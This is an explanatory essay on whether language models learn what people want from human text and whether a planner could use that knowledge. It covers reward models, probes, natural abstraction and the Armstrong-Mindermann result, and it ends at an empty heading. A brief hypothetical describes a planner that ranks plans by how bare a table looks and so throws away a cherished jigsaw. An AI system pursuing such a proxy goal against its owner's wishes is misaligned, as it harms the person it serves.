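# Do language models learn what people want from human text, and could a planner use what they learn?

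## What it means for a language model to know what people want

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by giving a neural network an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, and adjusting the network until it predicts that writing well. In their writing, people complain about landlords, review restaurants, ask whether to forgive a sister, and explain what they would have preferred. A program that predicts all this well may have learned a good deal about what people want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values, disagree about whether it has and whether a system that makes plans could use what it learned.

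Suppose someone tells a household assistant to clear the kitchen table before guests arrive. The table has dirty plates, a half-finished jigsaw and an unpaid bill on it. The plates should go to the sink, and the jigsaw should probably be moved in one piece to somewhere safe. The bill should go where its owner will see it but the guests won't. The request mentions almost none of this, and the assistant could also clear the table by throwing everything away.

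Roboticists have built test sets out of requests like this one. Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, give the example of a robot tidying a desk that has a carefully built Lego sports car on it. They collected photographs of 308 objects on 70 real surfaces and asked five people per object to pick the best of five ways of dealing with it. The annotators agreed 67% of the time on average. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the best treatment is sometimes unclear, and that a robot would then have to ask its owner. So nearly anyone could infer part of what a person making a request wants (don't throw away the bill), but another part depends on the person (does she mind if the jigsaw moves at all?). The benchmarks in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) isolate the personal part, because several actions satisfy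 the request but only one fits the user's unstated preferences. Those preferences come from synthetic profiles, however, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would do in real households.

### From predicting text to following requests

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure then shifts the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens.

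Nobody tells the network which outcomes are good. But if a sentence begins "We had people coming, so I broke up her jigsaw, and she", a network that gives "cried" a higher probability than "cheered" has in effect predicted something about what she wanted. Its penalty will be lower if the next word is "cried".

The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of its Olmo models, so they are a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. Two much shorter stages follow. The first, called midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The second extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is the base model. For the version with 32 billion weights, producing it took about 47 of the 56 days that the whole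 process lasted.

Predicting human writing may not account for everything a base model can do, because some base models are trained on more than found text. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages of training.

A base model continues text, and that is all it does. Given "Clear the kitchen table before the guests arrive", it may well produce the next chore on a list, or a sulky reply from a teenager in a novel. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, sums up this condition as "knowledge without behavior". Everything that turns a base model into an assistant or agent goes by the name of post-training, and it usually runs in this order:

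- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example dialogues, in which an assistant responds as the developers would like. The model learns to imitate them.
- Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, and makes the model more inclined towards the better kind.
- In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt that the model never makes never gets a score, so this stage mostly reshapes what is already there.

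Developers still follow this order, as with the open model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). But not all post-training concerns human preferences. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) limits reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check, to avoid the noise of a learned model of human preferences. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights part-way through training, and researchers can compare them to find out when an ability appears.

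### Stated, revealed and idealised preferences

"What people want" has at least three meanings. Stated preferences are what people say they want. Revealed preferences are what their choices suggest they want. Idealised preferences are what they would want if they were fully informed and had reflected. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes similar distinctions among the things an AI system might follow, and adds objective interests and moral values, which may differ from preferences of any kind.

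The owner of the kitchen table has said she wants it clear. Over the past three weeks she has moved the bill from one end of the table to the other, a choice that suggests she would rather not deal with it. If she knew that a late fee is due tomorrow, she might want the assistant to put the bill in her hand.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests how much the senses differ in practice. People chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then chose from 13 new pairs. A language model that saw only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, averaged over 267 people, and the same model with only the written instructions predicted 71%. With just two past choices, the model predicted as well as it did with the instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote worked about as well as the choice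 data, so much of the shortfall came from how people wrote their own. For about a quarter of the participants, though, their own instructions gave better predictions than their choices.

That experiment treats later choices as the correct answer, so it measures how well each source predicts revealed preferences and cannot show which sense of "what people want" deserves priority. People do not always endorse their own behaviour. The young social media users in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) blamed the gap between their stated and revealed preferences on a mismatch between platforms' incentives and their own values, and found alternatives based on stated preferences more satisfying.

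Idealised preferences are even harder to identify, because nobody can observe them. As Gabriel notes, we have to correct the preferences we do observe, and choosing how to correct them is not a purely empirical matter. Idealised preferences can also be harmful, since a well-informed person may still want to hurt someone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences of any sort are the wrong foundation, because people construct them from reasons and values. On that view, a list of everything the owner would choose would still leave out why she cares about the jigsaw.

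### Reward models

Post-training needs some way to turn human judgements into numbers. A reward model is a separate scorer that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Its training data are comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the one that a person (or, increasingly, another AI system) preferred. The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B:

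P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose plan A, which moves the jigsaw on a tray and props the bill beside the owner's keys, scores 2.0, and plan B, which sweeps everything into a box, scores 0.5. Then r_B − r_A is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the formula gives 1/1.22, or about 0.82. The reward model therefore predicts that people would favour A in about 82 of 100 such comparisons. Equal scores would give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the annotator picked A and 1.70 if they picked B.

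Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. In principle, a way of clearing the table and a poem that both score 2.0 need not be equally good.

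The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, a more general model of human choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. In this model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. With two options and a β of 1, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The model assumes that people pursue one scale of value with some random error, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real mistakes are systematic. If annotators regularly favour the longer answer, a reward model can fit their labels very well and learn that length is good.

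Developers usually build a reward model by further training a pretrained language model, since scoring a response requires understanding it. A good reward model is therefore ambiguous evidence about pretraining, because its accuracy may come partly from what the network had already learned from text and partly from the labels used in the further training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes some methods that have no separate reward model and instead compute an implicit reward from the language model's own token probabilities.

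### Linear probes

One way to separate the two is to look inside the network before anyone trains it on labels. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the network. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are weights and an offset learned in training the probe, and g turns the result into a prediction.

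To probe for the kitchen-table case, a researcher could run a base model on a thousand descriptions of someone clearing a table, half of them describing a clearing that the owner welcomed. The researcher would then train the probe on the activations from some of the descriptions and test it on the rest. High accuracy in the test would indicate that the activations carry information about what owners welcome, and that a weighted sum can extract it.

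A successful probe would not yet show that the network had worked out whether clearing a table is welcome. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews reasons for caution. A probe can memorise its training examples, and it can decode a surprising amount even from the activations of a network with random weights. One remedy is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. They would also need to check whether the table-clearing probe relies on vocabulary alone, since it may have learned only that "smashed" is a bad sign.

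A weighted sum's failure to recover the information is also ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may be there in a different form.

The most serious gap is between what a probe can read and what the network uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but when the researchers erased the directions that the depth probe relied on, accuracy on the harder versions of the task did not drop. When they cut the single connection that carried information from the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by about 97 percentage points. The networks had two layers, and the researchers did not test whether large models show the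 same split. Still, the result shows that a network does not necessarily rely on information that a probe can find in it.

### Four claims about knowing

Someone who says that a language model knows what people want may mean any of the following.

- The model predicts what people say about their wants. It gives a high probability to an owner's complaint about a broken-up jigsaw.
- The network holds this information in a form that one can read out simply, for instance with a linear probe.
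- The model's behaviour follows the information. An assistant built on it does move the jigsaw in one piece.
- The information serves as the goal of a planner, a system that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and picks one. The planner chooses among ways of clearing the table according to what the owner wants.

Later sections test these claims one at a time, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, provides a clear case of information that can be read from a model's activations but isn't reflected in its answers. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and also trained linear probes on their activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model. Many of the models' own answers were close to chance, and a considerable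 number rated the human texts as more AI-like. Simple word counts did at least as well as the probes, so the models often answered poorly even though the wording of the texts was enough to tell them apart.

Laubrock found the same problem in several base models on a different task, judging whether negated statements are true, and found that post-training fixed it. Neither task is about preferences, but the results show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what its activations contain, and that later training can make the two match more or less closely.

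The claim about planners requires more than accurate predictions and good behaviour. An assistant may describe the owner's wishes perfectly when asked, and may handle the jigsaw with care in every situation that resembles its training. Someone could still attach a planner to it that ranks plans by how bare the table looks in a photograph. Putting the jigsaw in a bin bag would then score very well, even though the model correctly predicts that the owner will be furious, because the planner doesn't use that prediction to rank plans.

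## The view that predicting human writing requires a model of what people want

An internal preference model is whatever inside a network lets it predict what people want, approve of or would choose. Some alignment researchers expect pretraining to produce one even if nobody deliberately trains for it, because what people want affects what they write. Suppose a cleaner boxes up a woman's jigsaw. The woman might write to her sister about it, leave the cleaner a lukewarm review, and ask a forum how to get a late fee waived. The three texts would share few words, but a reader who knew what she cared about could predict much of each.

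These researchers also expect the network to represent wants in a form simple enough for someone to find and use.

### Varied text and the people behind it

In 2021 Leo Gao, a member of the research collective EleutherAI, argued for this view using what he called the resolution of data. Text has higher resolution when fewer states of the world could have produced it.

Gao imagines a model that has to predict encyclopedia articles. It could learn only the correlations between words. It could also represent geese and sunsets, along with the thoughts of the people who see them and write about them. In principle, it could even simulate every particle on Earth, including those that make up the encyclopedia's editors. All three approaches could give identical predictions. If the encyclopedia is the model's only source, word correlations are far easier to learn than the alternatives, because people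 are complicated.

If tweets are added to the training text, the word-level model can reuse some grammar but has to learn nearly everything else afresh. The model of people needs only small additions, because people wrote both the tweets and the earlier text. Gao compares this to predicting a coin toss. A random number generator is enough for a list of heads and tails, but for a high-definition video of the toss, it may be easier to simulate the coin.

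Suppose, using invented numbers, that separate word statistics require 100 units of resources for every source of text, while a model of people requires 1,000 units once, plus 20 per source to capture how people write there. The model of people would then require fewer units in total once there are 13 or more sources.

| Sources of text | Separate word statistics | One model of people |
|---|---|---|
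| 1 | 100 | 1,020 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,240 |
| 13 | 1,300 | 1,260 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,000 |

The model of people takes up less of a network's limited weights once 100n exceeds 1,000 + 20n, which happens from the 13th source on. A network that uses fewer weights on one source has more left for lowering its penalty on the others. In theory, the particle simulation could eventually use even fewer weights. If it took a million units of weights once and one unit per source, it would use fewer than the model of people from the 52,579th source on. Gao does not expect this in practice, since even the richest data we could collect falls far short of what would be needed.

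The crossing point depends heavily on the assumptions. Real sources overlap, so the statistics of one help with the next. If overlap reduced the units needed for word-level statistics from 100 to 25 per source, the model of people would not need fewer units in total until the 201st source, and at 20 units or less per source it never would. A hundred similar review sites may therefore count as little more than one source. Gao suggests raising resolution with data such as text in many languages, images, video and synthetic data. He also points out that developers can make a particular concept easier to learn by choosing the data.

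Training may also fail to find a solution with a lower penalty, even if one exists. Gao expects networks to learn simple word patterns first, and perhaps no small step from those patterns towards a model of people would immediately lower the penalty. Gao himself describes the resolution argument as mostly intuition, with little experimental evidence for or against it.

He cares which kind of model a network learns, even if the outputs match, partly because he hopes developers could extract a reward model from a network that represents people. He also expects a network that models only the text to fail once the world changes enough. He concedes that writing is a lossy record of physical events, since it is easier to model what people think about a storm than to model the storm. This matters much less for preferences, because what people think is most of what the network should learn.

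### Natural abstraction

Gao's argument gives a reason to expect a network to model more than word patterns. An earlier essay, Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), suggests why the network would still model the world in much less detail than the level of individual particles.

Wentworth starts with a program that simulates every molecule in some group of people. It could predict anything they would do, and it contains all the information about their values, as their bodies do, but nobody could simply look up what they want. In the kitchen, the simulation would predict that salt water will run down the owner's face when she sees the jigsaw. To conclude that she minds, one would also need an account of which arrangements of molecules amount to minding. Wentworth calls this missing piece the embedding of values in the model. He uses "pointing to values" to mean specifying that embedding,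 for example to make the values a system's goal. On his account, the hard part is pointing to values, not finding a model that contains them somewhere.

A molecular simulation of a forest likewise contains trees but has no convenient marker for them. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have one, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations that responds to trees. Wentworth notes that this happens across quite different architectures and datasets, so it can't be explained by a feature of one particular design.

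He explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever about a thing helps to predict other things far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk affects the rest of the world, but the random motion of air molecules obscures the effect within a short distance. The tree's species and rough size still help to predict the forest on the next hill. A network with limited capacity therefore does better to keep the summary and drop the other details, which a full simulation can track.

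An obvious objection is that human values are a heap of impulses that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, so there is no reason for them to form a tidy concept. Wentworth replies that trees are just as much of an evolutionary jumble, and "tree" is a natural abstraction anyway. He grants that values are a property of people and not objects in their own right, and compares them to the branching pattern of a tree, which is one part of the information that the concept "tree" carries. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, neural networks included, end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of his doubt is about how to treat properties of this kind. (He puts the chance that this leads all the way to an aligned AI much lower, at about 10%, since later training would have to make use of the embedding.)

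### When two models must share a concept

The 2020 essay offers no proof that different predictors will form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove something close to it under strict conditions. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

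- Mediation: once you know the variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is an example of a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one chunk barely helps you predict the motion in a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any hidden variable the other agent uses that satisfies mediation. No weaker condition on the first agent's variable guarantees this, because the second agent could use X₁ itself as the hidden variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. The first agent's variable is then a function of the second's only if X₁ alone determines it, and the same goes for X₂.

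The result also holds approximately. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process with a second batch of 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first (a fair coin toss has one bit). The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

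One part of Wentworth and Lorell's result bears on values, though they do not discuss them. Any variable that can be recovered from each part of the data separately must be a function of any hidden variable that satisfies mediation. For example, a reader who did not know how people feel about humiliation could find out from either a large pile of private letters or a large pile of court records. So any model whose hidden variables fully explain what the two piles have in common must contain that information. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing that prediction requires a model of a widely shared preference.

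The theorem is much less useful for personal preferences. If the owner mentions the jigsaw only in her letters, the redundancy condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Even for shared preferences, the function in the theorem can be arbitrarily complicated, so computing it may take a great deal of work. The molecular simulation would satisfy the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition, and they also say that natural latents do not always exist.

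### Whether word patterns would be enough

A network might predict text about wants well by learning the patterns of such text in detail, without modeling what people want. Gao replies that this becomes too inefficient as the data becomes more varied. If he is right, a network should reuse the same representation of a value across very different kinds of writing.

There is some evidence that language models learn what people want. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise ten values in six open models, using only abstract descriptions of each value. The probes also detected those values in stories about concrete events and in reasoning about decisions. If the models had learned separate statistics for definitions and for stories, it is not obvious why the probes would work on both, unless the two kinds of text shared telltale vocabulary.

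Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied only base models, so post-training cannot explain the results. The study used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement draws on care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these concerns, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral sentences on the same topic. Each probe picks out a direction in activation space, and the cosine between two directions measures their similarity, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, the six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment. So the model represented the moral concerns as distinct but also represented something they have in common.

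That common element could be morality, but the experiment did not rule out emotional charge. The theory also predicts that the concerns will form two clusters, one of care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and one of loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these clusters, although with only six concerns the test could not have reached the usual threshold of significance. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different clusters. When an algorithm sorted the moral sentences by their activations without labels, its groups hardly matched the six concerns, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

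Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement of moral concepts to which ones appear in similar text. The experiment doesn't show whether the network modelled people or only learned how they write about morality, since either could produce this arrangement. It also tested moral concerns, which overlap with preferences but don't determine all of them, such as whether someone wants a jigsaw left where it is.

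### Whether a better predictor would use stranger concepts

Wentworth's argument assumes that networks use summaries because they lack the computing power to model the details. A much larger network could model more of them. It might then predict people very accurately using concepts that no person would recognise, without representing "what she wants" in any simple form. Wentworth accepts a version of this, but expects it only with far more computing power than anyone will have soon.

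One reply is that people name human concepts in the training text. They often write sentences like "she'd hate that" and "I wish you'd asked me first", and a network has to predict those sentences however strange its other concepts are. This is a good reason to expect the network to have some representation of wanting as people talk about it, but it doesn't show that the network would use that representation for its best predictions of what people choose.

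Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If capable models drifted towards alien concepts, one might expect their representations to diverge instead. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work as evidence that concepts converge in practice.

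Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. Wider layers inflate some of the measures, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with matching texts, then shuffled which text went with which image to measure how much similarity chance alone would produce. After they corrected for chance, the correlation between a language model's capability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each item's nearest neighbours.

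*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers drew the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items were linked, but agreed much less on how far apart items were. Neither team studied values. If the same pattern held for values, two models might both place breaking up a jigsaw next to tearing up a letter, but disagree about how far either is from ordinary tidying.

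Studies of moral concepts across several models are harder to interpret. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, used probes to read which ethical theory a model was drawing on at each step of its reasoning. The information was concentrated at layer 63 of 81 in one model and layer 17 of 81 in another. A concept found in one model may therefore be in a different place in another, though it may still be the same concept.

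*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence for shared concepts. For each of 14 models, the researchers used short moral stories to compute a direction that separates care from authority. They then added this direction to the model's activations while it answered questions about a different set of values, such as benevolence, tradition and conformity. The answers moved the way psychological theory predicts in 76% of the 84 combinations of model and value, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the value scores are broader versions of others, so there were fewer than 84 independent tests. Even so, the result suggests that many models connect values in roughly the way people do. Care and authority also fall on opposite sides of the division that Reblitz-Richardson could not find. The two results are compatible because this study measured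 effects on answers, while Reblitz-Richardson measured angles between probe directions in different models.

### Whether values are the kind of thing that has a simple representation

Wentworth became more cautious in a later comment under *Alignment By Default*, where he distinguished human values from their inputs and wrote that almost everyone had missed the distinction. He is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people and not about quantum fields or random sets of atoms. He is much less confident that the values themselves are natural abstractions, since they vary far more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. Elsewhere he said that the 70% estimate had been for the inputs, and raised it to at least 85%.

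The correction matters because the essay had attached that figure to a simple embedding of human values. A network with good concepts of jigsaws, bills, guests and embarrassment has the concepts needed to describe the owner's preferences, but it may still have no simple representation of how she ranks outcomes.

One can defend the stronger claim by limiting it to systems that have to predict people. An intelligent system would almost certainly not come up with human values on its own, but it is far more plausible that a system that has to predict people would form a compact concept of what they value. Similarly, an alien civilisation that had to predict a Test match would soon have a concise representation of the rules of cricket, even though it would never have invented them. Pretraining gives a network the task of predicting people. The concept it forms will depend on its data, so a network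 trained on medieval manuscripts would presumably learn what medieval writers valued.

Another problem is that "what people want" has several reasonable meanings. *contra steiner on too many natural abstractions* argues that naturalness can still pick out one of many candidate concepts because it comes in degrees. On this view, a concept is more natural if more learning algorithms favour it and if efficient models of the world represent it more simply, and AI systems should end up using the most natural concept in each cluster of similar concepts. The essay applies this to the part of human values that we would, if fully informed, be happy for a powerful system to pursue. But another concept in that cluster may be more natural. For example, "what people say in approval" is easy to learn from text and may well have a simpler representation.

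A commenter on Wentworth's essay makes a related point by distinguishing two meanings of "human values". The first is whatever an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. The commenter doubts that this is a natural abstraction, because a person could look at ten examples of it and not recognise what they had in common. The second is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. A language model will surely learn that, and needs no theory of natural abstraction to do so. But people use the phrase in contradictory ways, and often to show off or signal loyalty to their group.

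Another reader recast Wentworth's claim as one about how much data a system needs. If "what people want" has a short description in terms of concepts the network already has, a few labelled examples should be enough to pick it out. If not, it will take many. Experimenters can measure how many it takes, but they would have to choose labels that distinguish between the possible meanings of "what people want". In most descriptions of the kitchen, nobody should throw away the jigsaw, whether we go by what the owner says she wants, what she does or what she would want on reflection. These differ on the bill, which she keeps pushing to the other end of the table. A network that has learned mainly from what people write down is probably best at predicting what she would say about the bill.

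## The view that text does not settle what people want

A network could in principle learn to predict exactly what the owner will do with her bill and say about it. Some researchers argue that even this would not determine what she wants. Her behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she acts on it, so an observer who is wrong about one can still predict her behaviour correctly if an error about the other compensates.

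Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into mathematics. They describe a person with three objects. The policy, π, gives the action she takes in each situation. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it. The third object, p, turns wants into actions, and it includes her biases, forgetfulness and bad habits. (They call p a planner, but "decision procedure" avoids confusion with AI systems that plan.) A pair of p and R explains her behaviour if

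p(R) = π

The observer knows the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer cannot help. Every reward function R still fits, because for any R there is a decision procedure that ignores R and outputs π, and so satisfies the equation.

### Five explanations of an unpaid bill

Suppose that each evening the owner can either pay the bill or move it to the other end of the table, and for three weeks she has moved it. All the explanations below predict this equally well.

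| What she wants | How she acts on it | What a helper who believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| To pay on time | She puts off unpleasant tasks | Put the bill in her hand |
| To pay late and owe the fee | She acts as if she wanted the opposite, and puts off unpleasant tasks | Hide the bill |
| Nothing | She moves the bill whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| To move the bill every evening | She picks the action she wants most | Carry the bill to the other end for her |
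| Not to move the bill | She picks the action she wants least | Stop her from moving it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. In the fourth explanation, the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. Moving the bill scores 1 and paying it scores 0, so a person who takes the highest score moves it. The fifth explanation reverses both the reward and the way she chooses, so moving scores −1, paying scores 0, and she takes the lowest score. The second explanation reverses the sensible one in the same way. If −p is the procedure that treats any reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the owner who wants to pay late behaves exactly like the owner who wants to pay on time.

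A helper cannot guarantee a good result by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, its result is at least half as bad as the worst possible result under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Most people would reject the degenerate pairs as contrived. Scientists often make this idea precise by preferring the explanation that can be written as the shortest computer program. The length of that program is called the Kolmogorov complexity, K. Surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this preference doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs.

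A program for p and R becomes a program for π if you add an instruction that applies p to R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself: K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is the length of that instruction. But you can also turn a program for π into each degenerate pair by adding a few lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each addition takes 100. Then every pair takes at least 999,900 bits and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100, which puts them within 200 bits of the simplest possible explanation. Reversing both signs also takes few extra bits, so the owner who wants to pay late is about as simple as the one who wants to pay on time.

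This leaves open how complex the sensible pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each price was error. Judgements of what counts as an error also vary between cultures, and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. Their result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair takes a single character.

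A good objection to the conjecture is that the shortest program for the owner's behaviour may work by representing her wants and a flawed way of pursuing them. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it. The intricacy of human biases doesn't weaken this objection, because any program that reproduces her behaviour has to reproduce them too. The original argument might also prove too much. One could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

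This objection seems strong against the claim that a degenerate pair must win, but it is weaker against the reversed owner, since a program that picks the largest number is about as long as one that picks the smallest. A physicist who chose the wrong one of two equivalent theories would still predict every experiment correctly, but a helper who made the same mistake would hide the bill. The shortest program may also not divide into wants and a procedure. If it has a dozen interacting parts, someone still has to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct for.

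### Ambiguity between ordinary explanations

Economists run into a similar problem with plausible explanations. The owner may delay because she gives too much weight to tonight's nuisance, which economists call present bias, or because she is waiting for an evening when paying will be less trouble. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, give the example of a parking fine due within 30 days. One driver has no present bias, while another gives everything after today only 80% of its proper weight. The trouble of paying varies from day to day, and it can vary differently for the two drivers in such a way that their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 0.5%. If they haven't paid before the last day, each has a chance of just over 73% of paying then.

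Heidhues and Strack generalize the example by proving that any pattern in which the chance of completing a task never falls as the deadline approaches is consistent with any degree of present bias, provided that people either foresee their own bias perfectly or don't foresee it at all. In another of their examples, an analyst knows the average and the spread of the payoffs but has to guess the shape of their distribution. The person gives the future its full weight, 1. The analyst's best estimate of that weight is about 0.82 when assuming a normal distribution and about 0.56 when assuming an extreme value distribution.

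A different kind of data can help. The analyst can identify the bias from 20 days of data if they also know what the person would pay each day to keep the task open and already know how much the person discounts the future in general. Five days of data provide almost no information about the bias. People who write about their own delays may also provide a different kind of data.

### What regrets and excuses add

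The owner might tell her sister, "I meant to pay it, I just couldn't face opening the envelope." This explanation separates what she wanted from what went wrong. Human writing is full of such explanations and other people's judgments of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which neither observation nor simplicity provides. A network that predicts human writing has to learn a great deal about how people apply these assumptions.

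The essay *Normative assumptions* examines one such assumption, that expressions of regret reveal what someone really wanted. In its example, a person randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Without the assumption, her words are only sounds, and she might prefer the phone but enjoy saying "happy" whenever she holds a sword. The assumption implies that she prefers the sword, but she could still be completely anti-rational if she wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails.

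Her other actions can make that explanation less plausible, for example if she also tries to get the sword. Someone who is good at getting what she wants but always fails at lying needs a more complicated decision procedure than someone who is good at both. If she behaves consistently over many variations of the test, the simpler explanation is that she is rational and means what she says. Once we assume some connection between words and wants, simplicity again helps to identify what someone wants.

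The assumption is sometimes false. If a beloved but formal relative gave her the present, her thanks are poor evidence of what she wanted. Whether to believe an expression of regret depends on the context in complicated ways, and listing the many exceptions would bring back much of the complexity that the assumption was meant to avoid. A second essay called *Normative assumptions* says we don't simply ask people what they value because they lie, mislead and have biases. One could train a system to discount lies, but whoever labels the training examples would need some other way to know what the speakers wanted.

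Psychology papers might supply some of those labels. They describe what people did and then explain why it was a mistake, so a language model could learn to produce the explanation from the description. It would learn, for example, that when people's social security numbers affect the prices they will pay, psychologists treat this as a bias rather than a preference for prices close to those numbers. Someone would still have to connect the descriptions to real situations.

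Experiments suggest that this knowledge is useful. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a language model estimates how likely each human judgement is to be biased, and the training method then sets β, the assumed reliability of a choice, separately for each judgement. This improves the learned reward even though the model often can't be certain which judgements are biased. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that states its guesses about a person's preferences in ordinary language and lets the person correct them. The corrections sometimes made its predictions of choices more accurate and consistently made people more willing to endorse the preferences it inferred, which suggests that words add something that choices leave out.

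### Whether statements escape the theorem

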